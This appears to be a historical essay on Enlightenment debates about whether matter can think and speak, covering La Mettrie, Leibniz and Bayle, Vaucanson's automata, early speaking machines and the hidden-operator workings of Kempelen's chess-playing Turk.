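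Locke's reply works against anyone who claims to know that thinking matter is impossible, but it gives no reason to believe that any matter thinks and doesn't explain how matter would have to be arranged to do so. La Mettrie, in *Man a Machine*, thought Locke had asked the question in the wrong form. Asking whether matter considered only in itself can think is like asking whether matter can tell the time. A lump of brass can't tell the time until a clockmaker makes it into a clock, and God doesn't then have to add a power of timekeeping. This is a little unfair to Locke, who did write of matter "fitly disposed", but La Mettrie moved the discussion from what God might add to matter to what its arrangement might do.

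The English chemist and minister Joseph Priestley carried Locke's point about gravity further in *Disquisitions Relating to Matter and Spirit* (1777). He attacked the view that matter is solid and inert, and so the opposite of mind. Priestley argued that experiments reveal only powers of attraction and repulsion, and that a substance made up of powers is not obviously unfit to think. He added that we find thought only where there is a brain, and that thought is impaired when the brain is. As a Christian, Priestley expected God to raise the dead, so he did not need a soul that could live without a body. His position showed that Stillingfleet was wrong to suppose that hope of an afterlife had to depend on an immaterial soul. But attraction and repulsion are no more like thinking than solidity is, so Priestley weakened an objection to thinking matter without explaining how matter thinks.

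### The ship and the walking machine

Leibniz believed that soul and body never act on each other, but that God made each so well that they always agree, like two accurate clocks with no connection between them. He called this theory the pre-established harmony. It implies that the body does everything a person does, including talking, with no help from the soul.

The French Protestant scholar Pierre Bayle, who lived in Rotterdam, found this incredible. He raised his objections in his *Historical and Critical Dictionary*, in notes to an article on Rorarius, a sixteenth-century writer who had argued that animals use reason better than people do. Des Chene (2005), in *Bayle's Rorarius*, writes that Bayle posed his problem in the terms of Aristotelian and Cartesian philosophy, though he accepted neither. A modern translation, *Leibniz's exchange of views with Bayle* (2017), includes Bayle's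 note from the second edition of 1702 and Leibniz's comments and reply.

Bayle asked his readers to imagine a ship with no senses, knowledge or pilot that for years always finds a favourable wind, avoids the rocks, anchors where it should and makes for harbour exactly when it needs to. He expected some people to say that a ship's nature would prevent even God from giving it this ability. But he thought the human body, as Leibniz described it, would be even more astonishing. On Leibniz's account, Julius Caesar's body would have gone to the Senate at the right time and spoken the same words even if God had destroyed his soul the day after creating it. Bayle could not see how a blind force could follow its instructions in a body with an almost infinite number of parts, while hot, cold, wet and dry particles batter it from all sides. His worry is close to the one behind Descartes's action test.

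Leibniz wrote beside the remark about Caesar, "There's nothing strange about that." In his 1702 reply, he first argued that a man could undoubtedly make a machine capable of "walking around a town for a time" and turning exactly at certain street corners. A much better but still finite mind could foresee and avoid far more obstacles. If the world were made of a finite number of atoms that obeyed mechanical laws, such a mind could predict everything in a given period. It could then build Bayle's ship, or a body that could simulate a man. Leibniz said these feats differ from the walking machine only in degree, which may make them less probable but not impossible.

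The argument implies that a machine could pass any language test it was actually given if its builder knew the future, because the builder would have foreseen the tester's questions. Preparing for every possible conversation would take forever, but this builder would need to prepare only for those that will take place. Someone who hears a remark every ten seconds, sixteen hours a day, for seventy years hears about 150 million remarks. At one reply a second, the builder could prepare all the replies in under five years.

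No human builder has this foresight, and even a machine built with it would have given the same answer if the tester had changed her mind and asked something else. Its words would fit the question without depending on it, whereas Descartes wanted answers to the meaning of what people say. Bayle made a similar point about servants. Even if they were machines, their master's words would still have to disturb their organs before they could obey. Leibniz correctly replied that some mechanical servants, such as an alarm clock that signals its owner, don't wait for a signal themselves, but an alarm clock doesn't take orders.

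Leibniz's account of real human bodies does not depend on this example. He thought each body contained infinitely many devices, so sounds could act on its organs and produce speech by ordinary mechanical causes. Even the most abstract reasoning, he argued, involves symbols that something in the body can register. For example, a mathematician who thinks about the square root of minus one also imagines the sign for it. This resembles Hobbes's account of reasoning with names, and Leibniz conceded that "nothing that happens on the outside of a man" could refute the materialists.

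Leibniz still thought the materialists were wrong because, in his view, shapes and motions cannot explain perception. He later illustrated this claim by imagining a walk through a thinking machine as big as a mill. So he kept the soul but gave up Descartes's outward evidence for it. Descartes had treated a machine that could do more than he thought machines could as a remote exception, possible perhaps for God, but Leibniz thought every human body was such a machine.

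### A doctor's case against the soul

La Mettrie had studied medicine in Leiden and served as a doctor with the French army. According to a eulogy by Frederick the Great, who later gave him refuge in Prussia, he caught a violent fever on campaign and came to believe that thought is only a result of how the bodily machine is organized. He published *Man a Machine* anonymously in Leiden at the end of 1747, with 1748 on the title page. Sorbonne Université's *Man a Machine and 18th century Automata* lists a 1749 English translation that credits the book to another Frenchman, the Marquis d'Argens.

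La Mettrie's *Man a Machine* draws on many medical observations and anecdotes. Opium puts a man to sleep against his will, and coffee relieves his worries. A soldier believes he still has the arm he lost. One Swiss judge was fair and even lenient when he fasted, but after a large dinner he could send the innocent to the gallows. La Mettrie concluded that states of the soul always go with states of the body. Descartes would have accepted much of this, because he too believed that the body affects the soul. Similarly, a damaged violin makes a violinist play badly, but the violinist is not part of the violin. To show that the soul is nothing separate from the body, La Mettrie needed the further premise that we should not add a soul if it explains nothing. He argued for this premise by asking why we should regard as double "what is manifestly one being".

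La Mettrie also listed experiments on bodies that no soul could be directing. A frog's heart beats for an hour or more outside the frog. He saw a drunken soldier cut off a rooster's head, after which the bird stood, walked, ran into a wall, turned round and kept running. The naturalist Abraham Trembley had cut up freshwater polyps and found that each piece grew into a complete animal in about a week. Descartes already thought that bodies could move without a soul, so the rooster didn't challenge his view. The polyps were harder to explain for anyone who compared living machines to fountains or clocks, because a clock can't regrow from one of its wheels. La Mettrie called the human body a machine that winds its own springs.

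La Mettrie's machines could also feel. He praised Descartes for proving that animals are machines, but he thought that a dog that bites its master and then crouches with an ashamed look feels real remorse. The word "machine" had therefore changed its meaning. Descartes took it to rule out thought, whereas La Mettrie regarded thinking as a property of organized matter, like electricity. He even suggested that Descartes had never believed in two substances and had only pretended to in order to get past the theologians. He offered no good evidence for this, and Descartes defended the distinction in his private letters as well.

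### Teaching an ape to speak

Descartes had argued that people and animals could not differ only in degree, because speech takes so little reason that a clever ape would then be able to learn it. La Mettrie agreed that a clever ape should be able to learn to speak, but argued that no one had given one a fair chance to do so.

La Mettrie began with anatomy. He argued that the brains of four-footed animals have much the same form as ours, but that the human brain is the largest in proportion to the body and the most folded, followed by those of the monkey, the beaver, the elephant, the dog, the fox and the cat. He thought very small differences might have large effects. A tiny fibre that no anatomist could find, he wrote, would have made idiots of the scholar Erasmus and the writer Fontenelle. If so much can depend on a fibre, explaining the difference between an ape and a man does not require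 a new kind of substance.

La Mettrie then proposed trying to teach an ape to speak. Johann Conrad Amman, a Swiss doctor working in the Netherlands, was famous for teaching deaf pupils to speak by having them watch and copy the movements of speech. La Mettrie would choose an ape that was neither too young nor too old, with the most intelligent face he could find, and send it to Amman's school or to an equally skilful teacher. He reasoned that apes have an advantage over deaf pupils because they can hear as well as see, and that they readily understand the signs people make to them. Their silence might come from a defect in the speech organs that training or surgery could remedy. He had very little doubt that a properly trained ape could learn to pronounce a language and therefore to know one. It would then be "a little gentleman", with as much matter for thinking as we have.

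The word "therefore" is the weak point. Descartes had already used the examples of parrots and of deaf people who sign to distinguish pronouncing words from knowing a language. Gunderson (1964) argues in *Descartes, La Mettrie, Language, And Machines* that La Mettrie never fully grasped this part of the doctrine. Descartes assumed that animals have the organs they would need for language, so he thought their silence called for a different explanation. To attribute that silence to small physical differences, La Mettrie had to show that this assumption was false. He concentrated on pronunciation instead, although his own remark about apes and signs suggests an easier way to run the experiment.

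Psychologists have since tried to teach apes both speech and signs. In the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee named Viki in their home and spent years teaching her to speak, but she learned to say only about four words. In the 1970s Herbert Terrace's team taught another chimpanzee, Nim, more than a hundred signs, but films of the lessons showed that he was often copying his teachers. Other researchers have reported better results with other apes, though none has learned to converse as a small child does. La Mettrie's forecast was wrong, and Descartes's observation about animals has held up rather well. But this doesn't show that humans have a soul, because a larger difference in the brain than La Mettrie supposed would explain the result just as well.

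La Mettrie also took seriously a story, repeated by Locke, about a parrot that could hold a sensible, connected conversation. Denis Diderot, who later became a leading materialist, wrote in his *Philosophical Thoughts* (1746) that if he found a parrot that could answer everything, he would declare without hesitation that it was a thinking being. Diderot thus agreed with Descartes that good answers are a sign of thought, and a materialist could hold that view without adding an immaterial soul.

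### Words before reason

Descartes held that people can talk because they have reason. La Mettrie argued the reverse, that language made people rational. Before there were words, he thought, man was just another animal, with less instinct than the others, and expressed his needs much as a hungry dog does. In his view, a geometrician learned to do difficult proofs the way a monkey learned to take his little hat off and put it on again, both through signs.

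La Mettrie described a child who holds small bits of wood but sees them only vaguely and cannot count them. Once someone attaches a little flag to each and numbers them, the child can tell them apart and count them, and in this way will learn all of arithmetic. La Mettrie supposed that sounds make fibres in the brain vibrate like violin strings, and that the fibres repeat the words that strike them. In his account, words and images of things leave traces side by side, so that one calls up the other. He took judgement and memory to be the imagination working on these traces, provided that it learns to hold its attention on one thing long enough to compare it with another.

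This is a better reply to Descartes than the ape. If language makes reason possible, then an animal's silence may show only that it has never had the right education, and a person without language would be in much the same position. Hobbes had partly anticipated this when he said that children have no reason until they can use speech. Leibniz would have disagreed. He held that animals, and often people too, expect what has usually followed before, but that only people can understand why something must follow. La Mettrie's account fits expectation much better than proof. It also doesn't explain who invented the first words if nobody could reason without them. He admitted he didn't know, but guessed that the people with the best-organized brains had taught the rest.

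### From a flute player to a talking man

Near the end of the book, La Mettrie turned from apes to automata. He wrote that a man is to the cleverest animals as the planetary clock of the Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens is to an ordinary watch. Showing the movements of the planets takes more wheels and springs than showing the hours. Jacques Vaucanson had needed more skill to make his mechanical flute player than his mechanical duck, and he would have needed still more to make a man who talks. La Mettrie wrote that such a machine was "no longer to be regarded as impossible", especially in the hands of "another Prometheus", the figure of Greek myth who shaped the first people out of clay.

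Both Gunderson and Noam Chomsky, who discussed La Mettrie in *Cartesian Linguistics* (1966), object that La Mettrie asserts that a machine could speak but doesn't show how. The objection is sound for the automata. Vaucanson could make his flute player perform more tunes by adding mechanism, but its audience could not change the tune by asking it a question. A talking man built on the same plan would only recite, and Descartes had never denied that a machine could do that. Adding wheels and springs would not make it converse unless someone worked out how they could produce a suitable reply to a remark. The vibrating fibres might explain how a person repeats a word he has heard, but they don't help much with conversation, where most sentences are new.

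La Mettrie knew that he could not explain how matter could think or feel. He wrote that we can connect thought with matter "without being able to see the links", and that he was as content not to know how matter comes to feel as not to be able to look at the sun without red glasses. But he did not need a mechanism to answer Descartes, who had offered an estimate and not a proof. La Mettrie claimed only that a talking machine should no longer be thought impossible, and he could fairly support that claim by pointing out that engineers had recently built things their grandparents would not have expected.

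He could also say that people are talking machines that nature had already made. On its own, this argument assumes the point Descartes disputed. The medical evidence makes it a reasonable bet, but it relies on the case for materialism and doesn't strengthen that case.

La Mettrie's best idea was about education, but he did not apply it to machines. Descartes's argument seems hard to answer as long as the maker has to install every reply, but nobody installs replies in a child. If experience can rearrange the parts of a brain, a talker can acquire arrangements that its maker never thought of. La Mettrie wanted to teach the ape and build the automaton, but he never suggested building an automaton and then teaching it, which is roughly what the developers of language models do.

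Diderot came closer to describing a machine that changes as it is used. In *D'Alembert's Dream*, written in 1769, he compared a philosopher to a harpsichord that can feel and remember. The senses are its keys, and both the world and the instrument itself strike them. A struck string goes on sounding and sets others vibrating, so that one idea calls up a second and the two together call up a third. His friend d'Alembert, a character in the dialogue, objects that somebody must be listening to the music, and Diderot answers that this harpsichord is both musician and instrument. Resonance may explain why a remark brings other things to mind, but it does not explain how a speaker picks from them one that makes a good reply.

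## What did the celebrated automata do, and what did audiences conclude?

When La Mettrie wrote that a talking machine was no longer impossible, he was thinking of the automata that Jacques Vaucanson had shown in Paris about ten years earlier. One of them played a real flute. Another, a duck, only appeared to digest its food. Later in the century, the Jaquet-Droz family of Swiss watchmakers built a figure that could write any short text its owner chose, and Wolfgang von Kempelen built a hand-operated machine that could pronounce a few phrases. All of this was consistent with what Descartes had granted, that machines might do many things as well as people or better, but it changed what people expected machines to do next.

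### A flute player with lungs

Vaucanson, a glove maker's son from Grenoble, had attended courses in anatomy and medicine before he turned to automata. He first showed his flute player on 3 February 1738, at the Saint-Germain fair in Paris. It was a life-sized faun, copied from a marble statue in the Tuileries Gardens, and it played twelve tunes. The figures on earlier musical clocks and organs had only mimed playing, but Vaucanson's, as Riskin stresses, actually played its instrument.

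An article of 1778, Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Androides*, explains how it worked. Clockwork turned an axle that pumped nine pairs of bellows in succession. Three pairs had a four-pound weight on top, three had a two-pound weight, and three had only the weight of their own boards, so the figure could blow with three different strengths. Pipes carried the air to reservoirs in its chest, and from there the air rose through a windpipe to the mouth. More clockwork turned a steel cylinder set with pegs, much like the drum of the organ at Tivoli. The pegs pressed on fifteen levers:

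- Seven levers raised and lowered the fingers, which had a skin of soft leather, to open and close the holes of the flute.
- Three opened the valves of the air reservoirs, to make the breath stronger or weaker.
- Four moved the lips, which could open, narrow, draw back or push forward.
- One moved the tongue, which let air into the flute or cut it off.

The tune at Tivoli repeated after each turn of the drum. Vaucanson avoided this with a screw on the cylinder's axle that moved the cylinder about an eighth of an inch sideways every turn, so different pegs pressed the levers each time. Because the screw had twelve threads, the figure could play for about twelve turns without repeating.

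To set the pegs, Vaucanson had to find out how flautists play. A list of fingerings was not enough, because a flautist can get different notes from the same fingering by blowing harder or reshaping the lips. He had one person play a tune while another beat time on the turning cylinder with a sharp stylus, marking out the measures. Riskin describes Vaucanson's memoir about the machine as the first known experimental and theoretical study of the flute's acoustics.

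Vaucanson's second musician was a shepherd that played a three-holed pipe with one hand and a drum with the other. From it he learned that the blowing pressure a note needed depended on the note before it, though he had assumed that a given fingering and pressure would always produce the same note. A D needed more pressure after an E than after a C, and he had to provide twice as many pressures as there were notes. Human pipers made this adjustment without knowing it. Descartes had contrasted acting from knowledge with acting from the disposition of one's organs, but a good piper evidently does both at once, since he knows which tune he is playing while his breath follows a rule he couldn't have stated.

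The flute player did not match a good human player. The flautist Johann Joachim Quantz, who taught Frederick the Great, complained that its lips moved too little. It had to blow harder to reach the high notes, which made them shrill.

### Why Vaucanson went to the Academy

After eight days at the fair, Vaucanson moved the flute player to a gilded hall in the Hôtel de Longueville, a mansion in the centre of Paris. About 75 people a day came to see it. He explained the mechanism to groups of ten or fifteen and then let the figure play. Riskin gives the entrance fee as three livres, roughly a week's wages for a Parisian worker. The historian Joan Landes, in *Vaucanson's Automata as Devices of Enlightenment* (2011), gives it as 24 sous, less than half as much, though few labourers can have gone at either price.

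Some visitors thought Vaucanson's musical automaton was a trick. The mathematician Condorcet, secretary of the Paris Academy of Sciences, described their suspicions in his eulogy of Vaucanson in the *Histoire de l'Académie Royale des Sciences*. They took the figure for a serinette, a small barrel organ used to teach tunes to canaries, and thought its moving fingers were mere charlatanry. Their suspicion was sensible, since a hidden organ and fingers that moved without playing would have been much easier to build.

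An exhibitor could not easily dispel such doubts himself, because he controlled what visitors saw, but the Academy could. Its members went together to the Hôtel de Longueville, and Vaucanson then read them his memoir. According to Condorcet, they found that the mechanism carried out exactly the same operations as a living flautist, and that Vaucanson had therefore imitated nature's means as well as its effects. Visitors could reportedly test the figure themselves by bringing another flute for it to play. This would rule out a specially prepared instrument, and if the tone changed with the flute, the sound could hardly have come from a hidden organ.

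The Academy's approval also helped Vaucanson's career. In 1741 he became royal inspector of silk manufactures, and he later won a place in the Academy for which Denis Diderot had also competed. Reviewers were already enthusiastic, and one called the flute player the most marvellous piece of mechanics ever made. In a poem of 1738, Voltaire called Vaucanson a rival to Prometheus, a comparison that La Mettrie later borrowed.

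### What went into the duck and what came out

Vaucanson added the duck to his show the following winter, along with the piper. According to the novelist Max Byrd's *Man as Machine* (2012), each wing contained more than 400 moving parts. The duck stretched out its neck to take grain from a visitor's hand, gulped it down, drank, muddied the water with its bill and, after a while, excreted. The Oxford scholar Joseph Spence thought a duck that only walked and swam would not have been so extraordinary, but he reported that this one ate with a good appetite, drank "moderately", tidied its feathers, sat quietly for a little while and then relieved itself.

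Vaucanson explained the duck in a letter to the abbé Desfontaines, a journalist. *The Popular Appeal of Automata* quotes the 1742 English translation at length. Vaucanson claimed that the food dissolved in the stomach and that pipes carried it to the anus, where a sphincter let it out. He added that digestion worked by "Dissolution, not Trituration, as some natural Philosophers will have it". Physicians of the time disagreed about whether the stomach dissolved food or ground it up (trituration), so Vaucanson was presenting his duck as evidence in a scientific dispute. He promised to explain the process later but seems never to have done so.

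Vaucanson made the duck's feathers of perforated copper so that visitors could see the works inside. He conceded that some people might have preferred ordinary feathers, but said he did not want anyone to suspect him of a "conceal'd or juggling Contrivance". He claimed only that the duck swallowed its corn, softened or dissolved it, and passed it out visibly changed, not that its digestion was perfect in the sense of making blood or nourishing the bird.

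Even this more modest claim was false. In a 1783 account of his travels, the German writer Friedrich Nicolai reported that the duck digested nothing. As Landes relates, bellows and tubes drew the food into the neck, where it stayed. At the right moment, a mechanism pushed a different substance, prepared beforehand, out of a compartment near the tail. The magician Jean-Eugène Robert-Houdin said he found the same thing in the 1840s, when he helped repair what its owner presented as Vaucanson's duck. He wrote that the droppings were breadcrumbs dyed green, and said he would happily have used the device in a conjuring trick.

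Vaucanson was open about the duck's wings, which visitors could inspect. But they couldn't learn from the wings what happened in the stomach, and they could only check the important claim, that the duck digested its food, by following a grain through it. Vaucanson didn't claim that the digestion produced blood or nourishment, and this modesty probably also made the rest of his account easier to believe. He had presented the flute player to the Academy, and its workings could withstand inspection, but readers had only his letter as evidence of the duck's digestion.

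Many people believed him. Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Automaton*, another article of 1778, stated as fact that the food came out "in a digested state" and repeated his claim that the duck worked by solution, not trituration. Condorcet, the secretary of the Academy, wrote in his eulogy after Vaucanson's death in 1782 that the grain underwent a sort of trituration, though neither process took place in the duck. He excused Vaucanson on the grounds that physicians might have guessed wrongly about digestion, or that nature might use means he couldn't imitate.

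In his best-known remark on the subject, Voltaire joked to friends that without the voice of the opera singer Le Maure and Vaucanson's duck, they would have nothing to remind them of the glory of France. Byrd and many others quote him as writing "shitting duck", but Art and Popular Culture's *Jacques de Vaucanson* points out that this is a misquotation. The French has only "the duck of Vaucanson".

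### A donkey at the loom

Vaucanson sold his automata in 1742 to a group of Lyon businessmen, who showed them at the Haymarket Theatre in London. By then he was working on silk. In his eulogy of Vaucanson for the Académie des Sciences, Condorcet defined a mechanician as someone who, among other things, gets machines to perform operations that had previously required human intelligence. His best example is Vaucanson's response to supporters of the silk manufacturers, who argued, when the government was considering granting the manufacturers privileges, that a silk weaver needed uncommon intelligence. Vaucanson built a machine on which a donkey could make flowered cloth.

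Condorcet thought Vaucanson was entitled to this small revenge, because silk workers in Lyon had once chased him with stones after hearing that he meant to simplify their looms. Vaucanson regarded the machine as a joke, but Condorcet took it more seriously because workers would need less strength, less intelligence and a shorter apprenticeship to tend such looms.

The donkey-powered loom showed that once someone had worked out a pattern, nobody needed to think about it again each time the loom made the cloth. It did not show that weavers had never needed intelligence, because the donkey supplied only the power and somebody first had to build the pattern into the machine. The same is true of the flute player's twelve tunes.

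Vaucanson also planned an automaton that would demonstrate the circulation of the blood, with all its vessels made of rubber. Louis XV took an interest and ordered an expedition to Guiana, where the rubber came from, but the officials were so slow that Vaucanson lost patience. In 1744 the surgeon Claude-Nicolas Le Cat described an even more ambitious machine to a crowded meeting at the Academy of Rouen. It was an artificial man with heart, lungs, liver and bladder, which would breathe, bleed, digest and speak. Neither man is known to have finished his machine, but respectable people evidently thought such projects worth funding or going to hear about.

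### The Jaquet-Droz writer

Pierre Jaquet-Droz and his son Henri-Louis, with two assistants, built three figures between 1767 and 1774. One is a woman who plays a small keyboard instrument by pressing the keys with her fingers. Her eyes move with the music, and her chest rises and falls as if she were breathing. Another is a boy who draws pictures, including a portrait of Louis XV. The third is a boy at a desk who writes with a goose quill, which he dips in ink and shakes to remove drops. All three survive in Neuchâtel.

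The writer is the most remarkable of them because its owner can change the text. The figure contains a stack of cams, discs with shaped edges. As the cams turn, their edges push levers that guide the pen across the paper, up and down the line, and on or off the page. Each character has its own set of cams. A separate wheel has forty settings, one for each place in the text. Each setting raises or lowers the stack to bring one character's cams against the levers. After the figure writes that character, the wheel advances to the next setting.

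With, say, thirty possible characters, forty places allow 30^40, or about 10^59, different texts. The Jaquet-Droz family made one mechanism for each character and a wheel to put the characters in order, so they did not need a separate mechanism for each text, just as Pascal did not need one for each sum.

The writer still could not pass Descartes's language test, because someone has to choose the text and set the wheel. According to *The Popular Appeal of Automata*, it has written "I think, therefore I am", but only because someone put those letters on the wheel.

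### Could a machine pronounce words?

Desfontaines, who had praised the flute player in 1738, predicted in the same review that no machine would ever speak. His objection concerned anatomy, not understanding. He thought that nobody could find out exactly what happens in the larynx and glottis, or follow all the folds and rubbings of the tongue. Several learned men shared this view. Around 1700 the royal physician Denys Dodart had argued that the voice depends on tiny constrictions of the glottis that no craftsman could imitate. Bernard de Fontenelle, then secretary of the Academy, commented that nature can use materials that we do not have.

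Descartes had doubted that a machine could converse, but not that it could utter words. The eighteenth-century sceptics made the weaker objection that a machine could not produce the sounds of speech. An engineer could hope to overcome this with better materials, and a machine might then refute the sceptics without being able to converse.

People tried to build talking machines from the 1770s on. Erasmus Darwin, an English physician and the grandfather of Charles Darwin, made a wooden mouth with leather lips and a silk ribbon for a larynx. It said "mama", "papa", "map" and "pam" in a plaintive tone. The abbé Mical's two gilded heads recited a dialogue in praise of the king. One announced that the king gave peace to Europe, and the other replied that peace crowned the king with glory. The heads were hoarse and swallowed some of their letters. The academicians who examined them called their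 pronunciation "very imperfect" but approved of them as an imitation of the natural organs of speech. The heads' lines fit together only because Mical had arranged them that way, as a playwright does.

Kempelen worked on speech for about twenty years and published his results in 1791. His finished machine had a bellows for lungs, an ivory reed for the glottis, a rubber mouth and two small tubes for nostrils. The operator sat in full view, pressing the bellows with his forearm and working the levers and nostrils with the fingers of the same hand. Two levers sounded whistles for the hissing consonants, and a third dropped a wire onto the reed to make an R. He cupped his other hand over the machine's mouth to shape the vowels.

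At first Kempelen tried to produce each sound separately and combine them into words. The result was unintelligible because neighbouring sounds in speech shape one another. He concluded that sounds become distinct only through their proportions to each other and their connection in whole words and phrases. Vaucanson had found something similar about the pressure of a piper's breath. Kempelen also noticed how much listeners relied on context to understand the machine's blurred speech, which made it hard to judge how well the machine spoke.

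The machine said "Mama", "Papa" and "come with me to Paris" in an indistinct, childish voice. Kempelen and his supporters presented it as a demonstration that a speaking machine could be built, rather than as a finished one. That description was fair, and the demonstration was enough to answer Desfontaines, but it did not answer Descartes's objection, since the operator supplied all the words. Acoustics Today partly credits Vaucanson's flute player for the speaking machines, because its pinned cylinder offered a way to control many moving parts and gave inventors the confidence to try.

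In 1828 the Cambridge scientist Robert Willis complained that earlier investigators had treated vowels as a function of the human body rather than a matter of acoustics. He showed that one could make vowel sounds without copying a mouth. The public was also losing interest in talking heads. In 1844 the German immigrant Joseph Faber exhibited one in New York that he played from a seventeen-key keyboard. It could pronounce every vowel and consonant, but hardly anyone came to see it. Even the showman P. T. Barnum, who later took it to London, could not make it a success.

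### Descartes's mechanical daughter

In the usual version of a popular story, Descartes is so grief-stricken by the death of his young daughter Francine that he builds a mechanical girl in her likeness and takes it on a voyage. The ship's captain opens its box, sees the figure move and throws it into the sea as a work of the devil.

Descartes's daughter Francine was real and died in 1640, aged five, but the historian Minsoo Kang, who has traced the story of the mechanical girl, treats it as a fable. The story first appeared in print in 1699, almost half a century after Descartes's death. In that version, an admirer of Descartes says that he never had an illegitimate daughter, and that the rumour arose from an automaton he had built to show that animals have no souls. Later storytellers restored the daughter and added his grief. The story is therefore evidence of how later generations imagined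 Descartes, who held that animals were machines, but not of what he built.

### Faith in machines, or doubt?

Historians disagree about why these machines mattered. Gaby Wood, in *Edison's Eve* (2002), treats them as part of an Enlightenment quest to create life by mechanical means. Byrd follows her and agrees that the flute player's most remarkable feature was its breathing. Church clocks had long included figures that struck bells, but in Byrd's view a figure with working lungs seemed to go beyond mechanics into biology, and so made people ask what it meant to be human. On this reading, automata reflected a growing faith that living things were machines.

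Riskin argues that the automata expressed as much doubt as faith that machines could reproduce life. In *The Defecating Duck* (2003), she describes them as philosophical experiments, which builders used to test how far a machine could reproduce a living creature and where it would fail. In her view, the duck dramatized two contradictory beliefs, that animals are machines and that they are the opposite of machines. She told Stanford University that audiences knew the duck was not alive but thought someone might one day really produce an artificial creature.

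Vaucanson's and Kempelen's methods support Riskin's account. Someone who only wanted to advertise mechanism would not have needed to measure a piper's breath note by note, and both men learned unexpected things from their machines. The duck's digestion fits her account less well. An experiment has to be able to fail, and this one could not, because the duck simply released breadcrumbs from a hidden compartment. Byrd himself calls Vaucanson "less a philosophical theorist than a practical, even greedy businessman", which is a problem for any reading of the duck as a statement of belief. Landes does not have to choose, because she sees the automata as both instruments of science and commercial entertainment. She also recalls that Diderot, before writing *D'Alembert's Dream*, warned his readers that "a man is not a machine".

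Simon Schaffer's essay *Enlightened Automata* (1999) argues that talk of human machines suited people who wanted to manage the bodies of others, such as workers and soldiers, while thinking of themselves as the ones who reasoned. Vaucanson's donkey-operated loom is strong evidence, since he built it to settle an argument about the status of weavers. The Jaquet-Droz keyboard player fits this argument less well. Adelheid Voskuhl's *Androids in the Enlightenment* (2013) compares it with a mechanical dulcimer player that belonged to Marie Antoinette. Musicians of the time learned to move their heads, eyes and bodies to show feeling and stir it in their listeners, and the makers built these gestures into the figures. Voskuhl thinks the machines raised the question of whether cultivated feeling was itself mechanical. She warns against reading into them a fear of factories and mass production, which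 came later.

These historians have little evidence from the ordinary visitors who paid to get in. Most of the surviving testimony comes from journalists, scholars and courtiers. The *Britannica* articles of 1778 at least show what an educated reader could be expected to believe. The article on automata retells an ancient story that Archytas of Tarentum made a wooden pigeon that could fly, and says this should not seem at all incredible to anyone who considers two modern machines, Vaucanson's flute player and Kempelen's chess player. Although the chess player had a man inside, the article calls it the greatest masterpiece in mechanics that had ever appeared.

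## How did exhibitors hide people inside machines, and how were they found out?

In the early 1660s an organist from Troyes named Raisin brought a spinet, a kind of small harpsichord, to the court of Louis XIV. It seemed to play tunes by itself whenever he told it to. According to Grimarest's life of the playwright Molière (1705), the queen was frightened, the king ordered Raisin to open the instrument, and Raisin's small son came out.

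An exhibitor who hid a person in a machine always risked someone asking to look inside. Wolfgang von Kempelen dealt with this by opening his chess player himself before the game and inviting the audience to look. The chess player, known as the Turk, was a life-sized figure in Turkish dress seated behind a chest with a chessboard on top. Kempelen built it after he watched a Frenchman perform magnetic experiments for the Empress Maria Theresa and told her he could make something more surprising. He first showed it in Vienna in 1770 and toured with it in the 1780s.

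After Kempelen died in 1804, his son sold the Turk to Johann Nepomuk Maelzel, a Bavarian musician and showman, who exhibited it around Europe and, from 1826, in the United States. Maelzel died in 1838. A Philadelphia doctor, John Kearsley Mitchell, then bought the machine with some friends and put it back together. It burned in 1854. Three years later, *The Last of a Veteran Chess Player*, by the doctor's son, Silas Weir Mitchell, explained how it had worked.

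### Opening the doors

The chest was three and a half feet long, two feet deep and two and a half feet high. It stood on castors so that nobody would suspect a trapdoor in the floor. It contained a small cupboard and a large one, with a long drawer below them.

Robert Willis, the Cambridge scientist who later studied vowel sounds, was about twenty when he watched Maelzel's performances in London. Willis (1821), in *An Attempt to Analyse the Automaton Chess Player*, recorded the order in which Maelzel opened the doors. George Allen, a Pennsylvania professor who had known Maelzel, later explained where the operator was at each stage. Evans (1939), in *Edgar Allan Poe and Baron von Kempelen's Chess-Playing Automaton*, quotes Allen's explanation. Together they give this sequence:

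1. The exhibitor opens the front of the small cupboard, which is full of wheels and levers. He goes round to the back, opens a little door behind the same cupboard and holds a candle there, so that light glimmers through the works. The operator is sitting in the large cupboard, whose doors are still shut.
2. The exhibitor takes the candle away and locks the little back door. He walks round to the front and pulls out the drawer to get the chessmen. Meanwhile the operator slides into the back of the small cupboard, behind the machinery, and a screen hides him. The front door of that cupboard stays open, as if there were nothing to hide.
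3. The exhibitor opens the large cupboard at the front and back and holds the candle there too. Apart from a few brass parts, it is empty.
4. He wheels the chest round with its front doors swinging loose, lifts the Turk's robe and opens doors in its back and thigh. The little door behind the operator's head remains locked.
5. He closes everything, spends some time at the back pretending to adjust the works, takes a long pipe out of the Turk's hand and winds the machine with a key. The game begins.

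According to Mitchell, the operator sat on a low seat that slid along greased iron rails, with his legs stretched out behind the drawer. The drawer looked as deep as the chest, but its back was on wheels and stopped well short, leaving a trough more than a foot wide. The brass parts in both cupboards were thin dummies.

The spectators saw into each cupboard, but never completely into both at once. Willis calculated that nearly half of the chest was hidden when most of them believed they had seen all of it. He also noticed how the exhibitor, Maelzel, disguised the one suspicious act, which was locking the little door. Maelzel left his keys hanging in a different door, as if through carelessness, so he seemed to have needed them for the other locks.

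Mitchell described a different order, in which Maelzel opened both front cupboards at once and shut them before turning the chest round. Allen replied that this would have weakened the proof that nobody was inside, and Willis's notes, made while the show was running, support Allen. The elder Mitchell had restored the machine himself, so the 1857 account is a good source on the machine's parts. It is less reliable on the performance, which he was remembering after twenty years or more.

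### Playing chess in a box

Once the doors were shut, the operator swung the dummy machinery and partitions against the walls, making the chest a single compartment. He took down the green cloth lining and uncovered a light burning inside the Turk's body. Above him was the underside of the chessboard, its squares numbered 1 to 64.

The opponent's chessmen contained magnets, and an iron disc hung on a small balanced lever below each square. When the opponent lifted a piece, the disc beneath it dropped and swung for a few seconds, which gave the operator time to notice. When the opponent put the piece down on another square, the disc there jumped up against the board.

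The operator could tell from the discs only that a piece had moved from, say, square 12 to square 28. To know which piece it was, he repeated every move on a second board in front of him, which had holes in its squares for the pegs on its chessmen. The Turk's own chessmen needed no magnets, because the operator already knew where he had put them.

The hidden operator moved the Turk's arm with a pantograph, a jointed frame that copies a movement from one place to another. When he put its steel point into a hole on his own board, the Turk's hand came to rest over the matching square above. A slight turn of the lever opened or closed the fingers. He also set noisy wheels going so the audience would hear clockwork.

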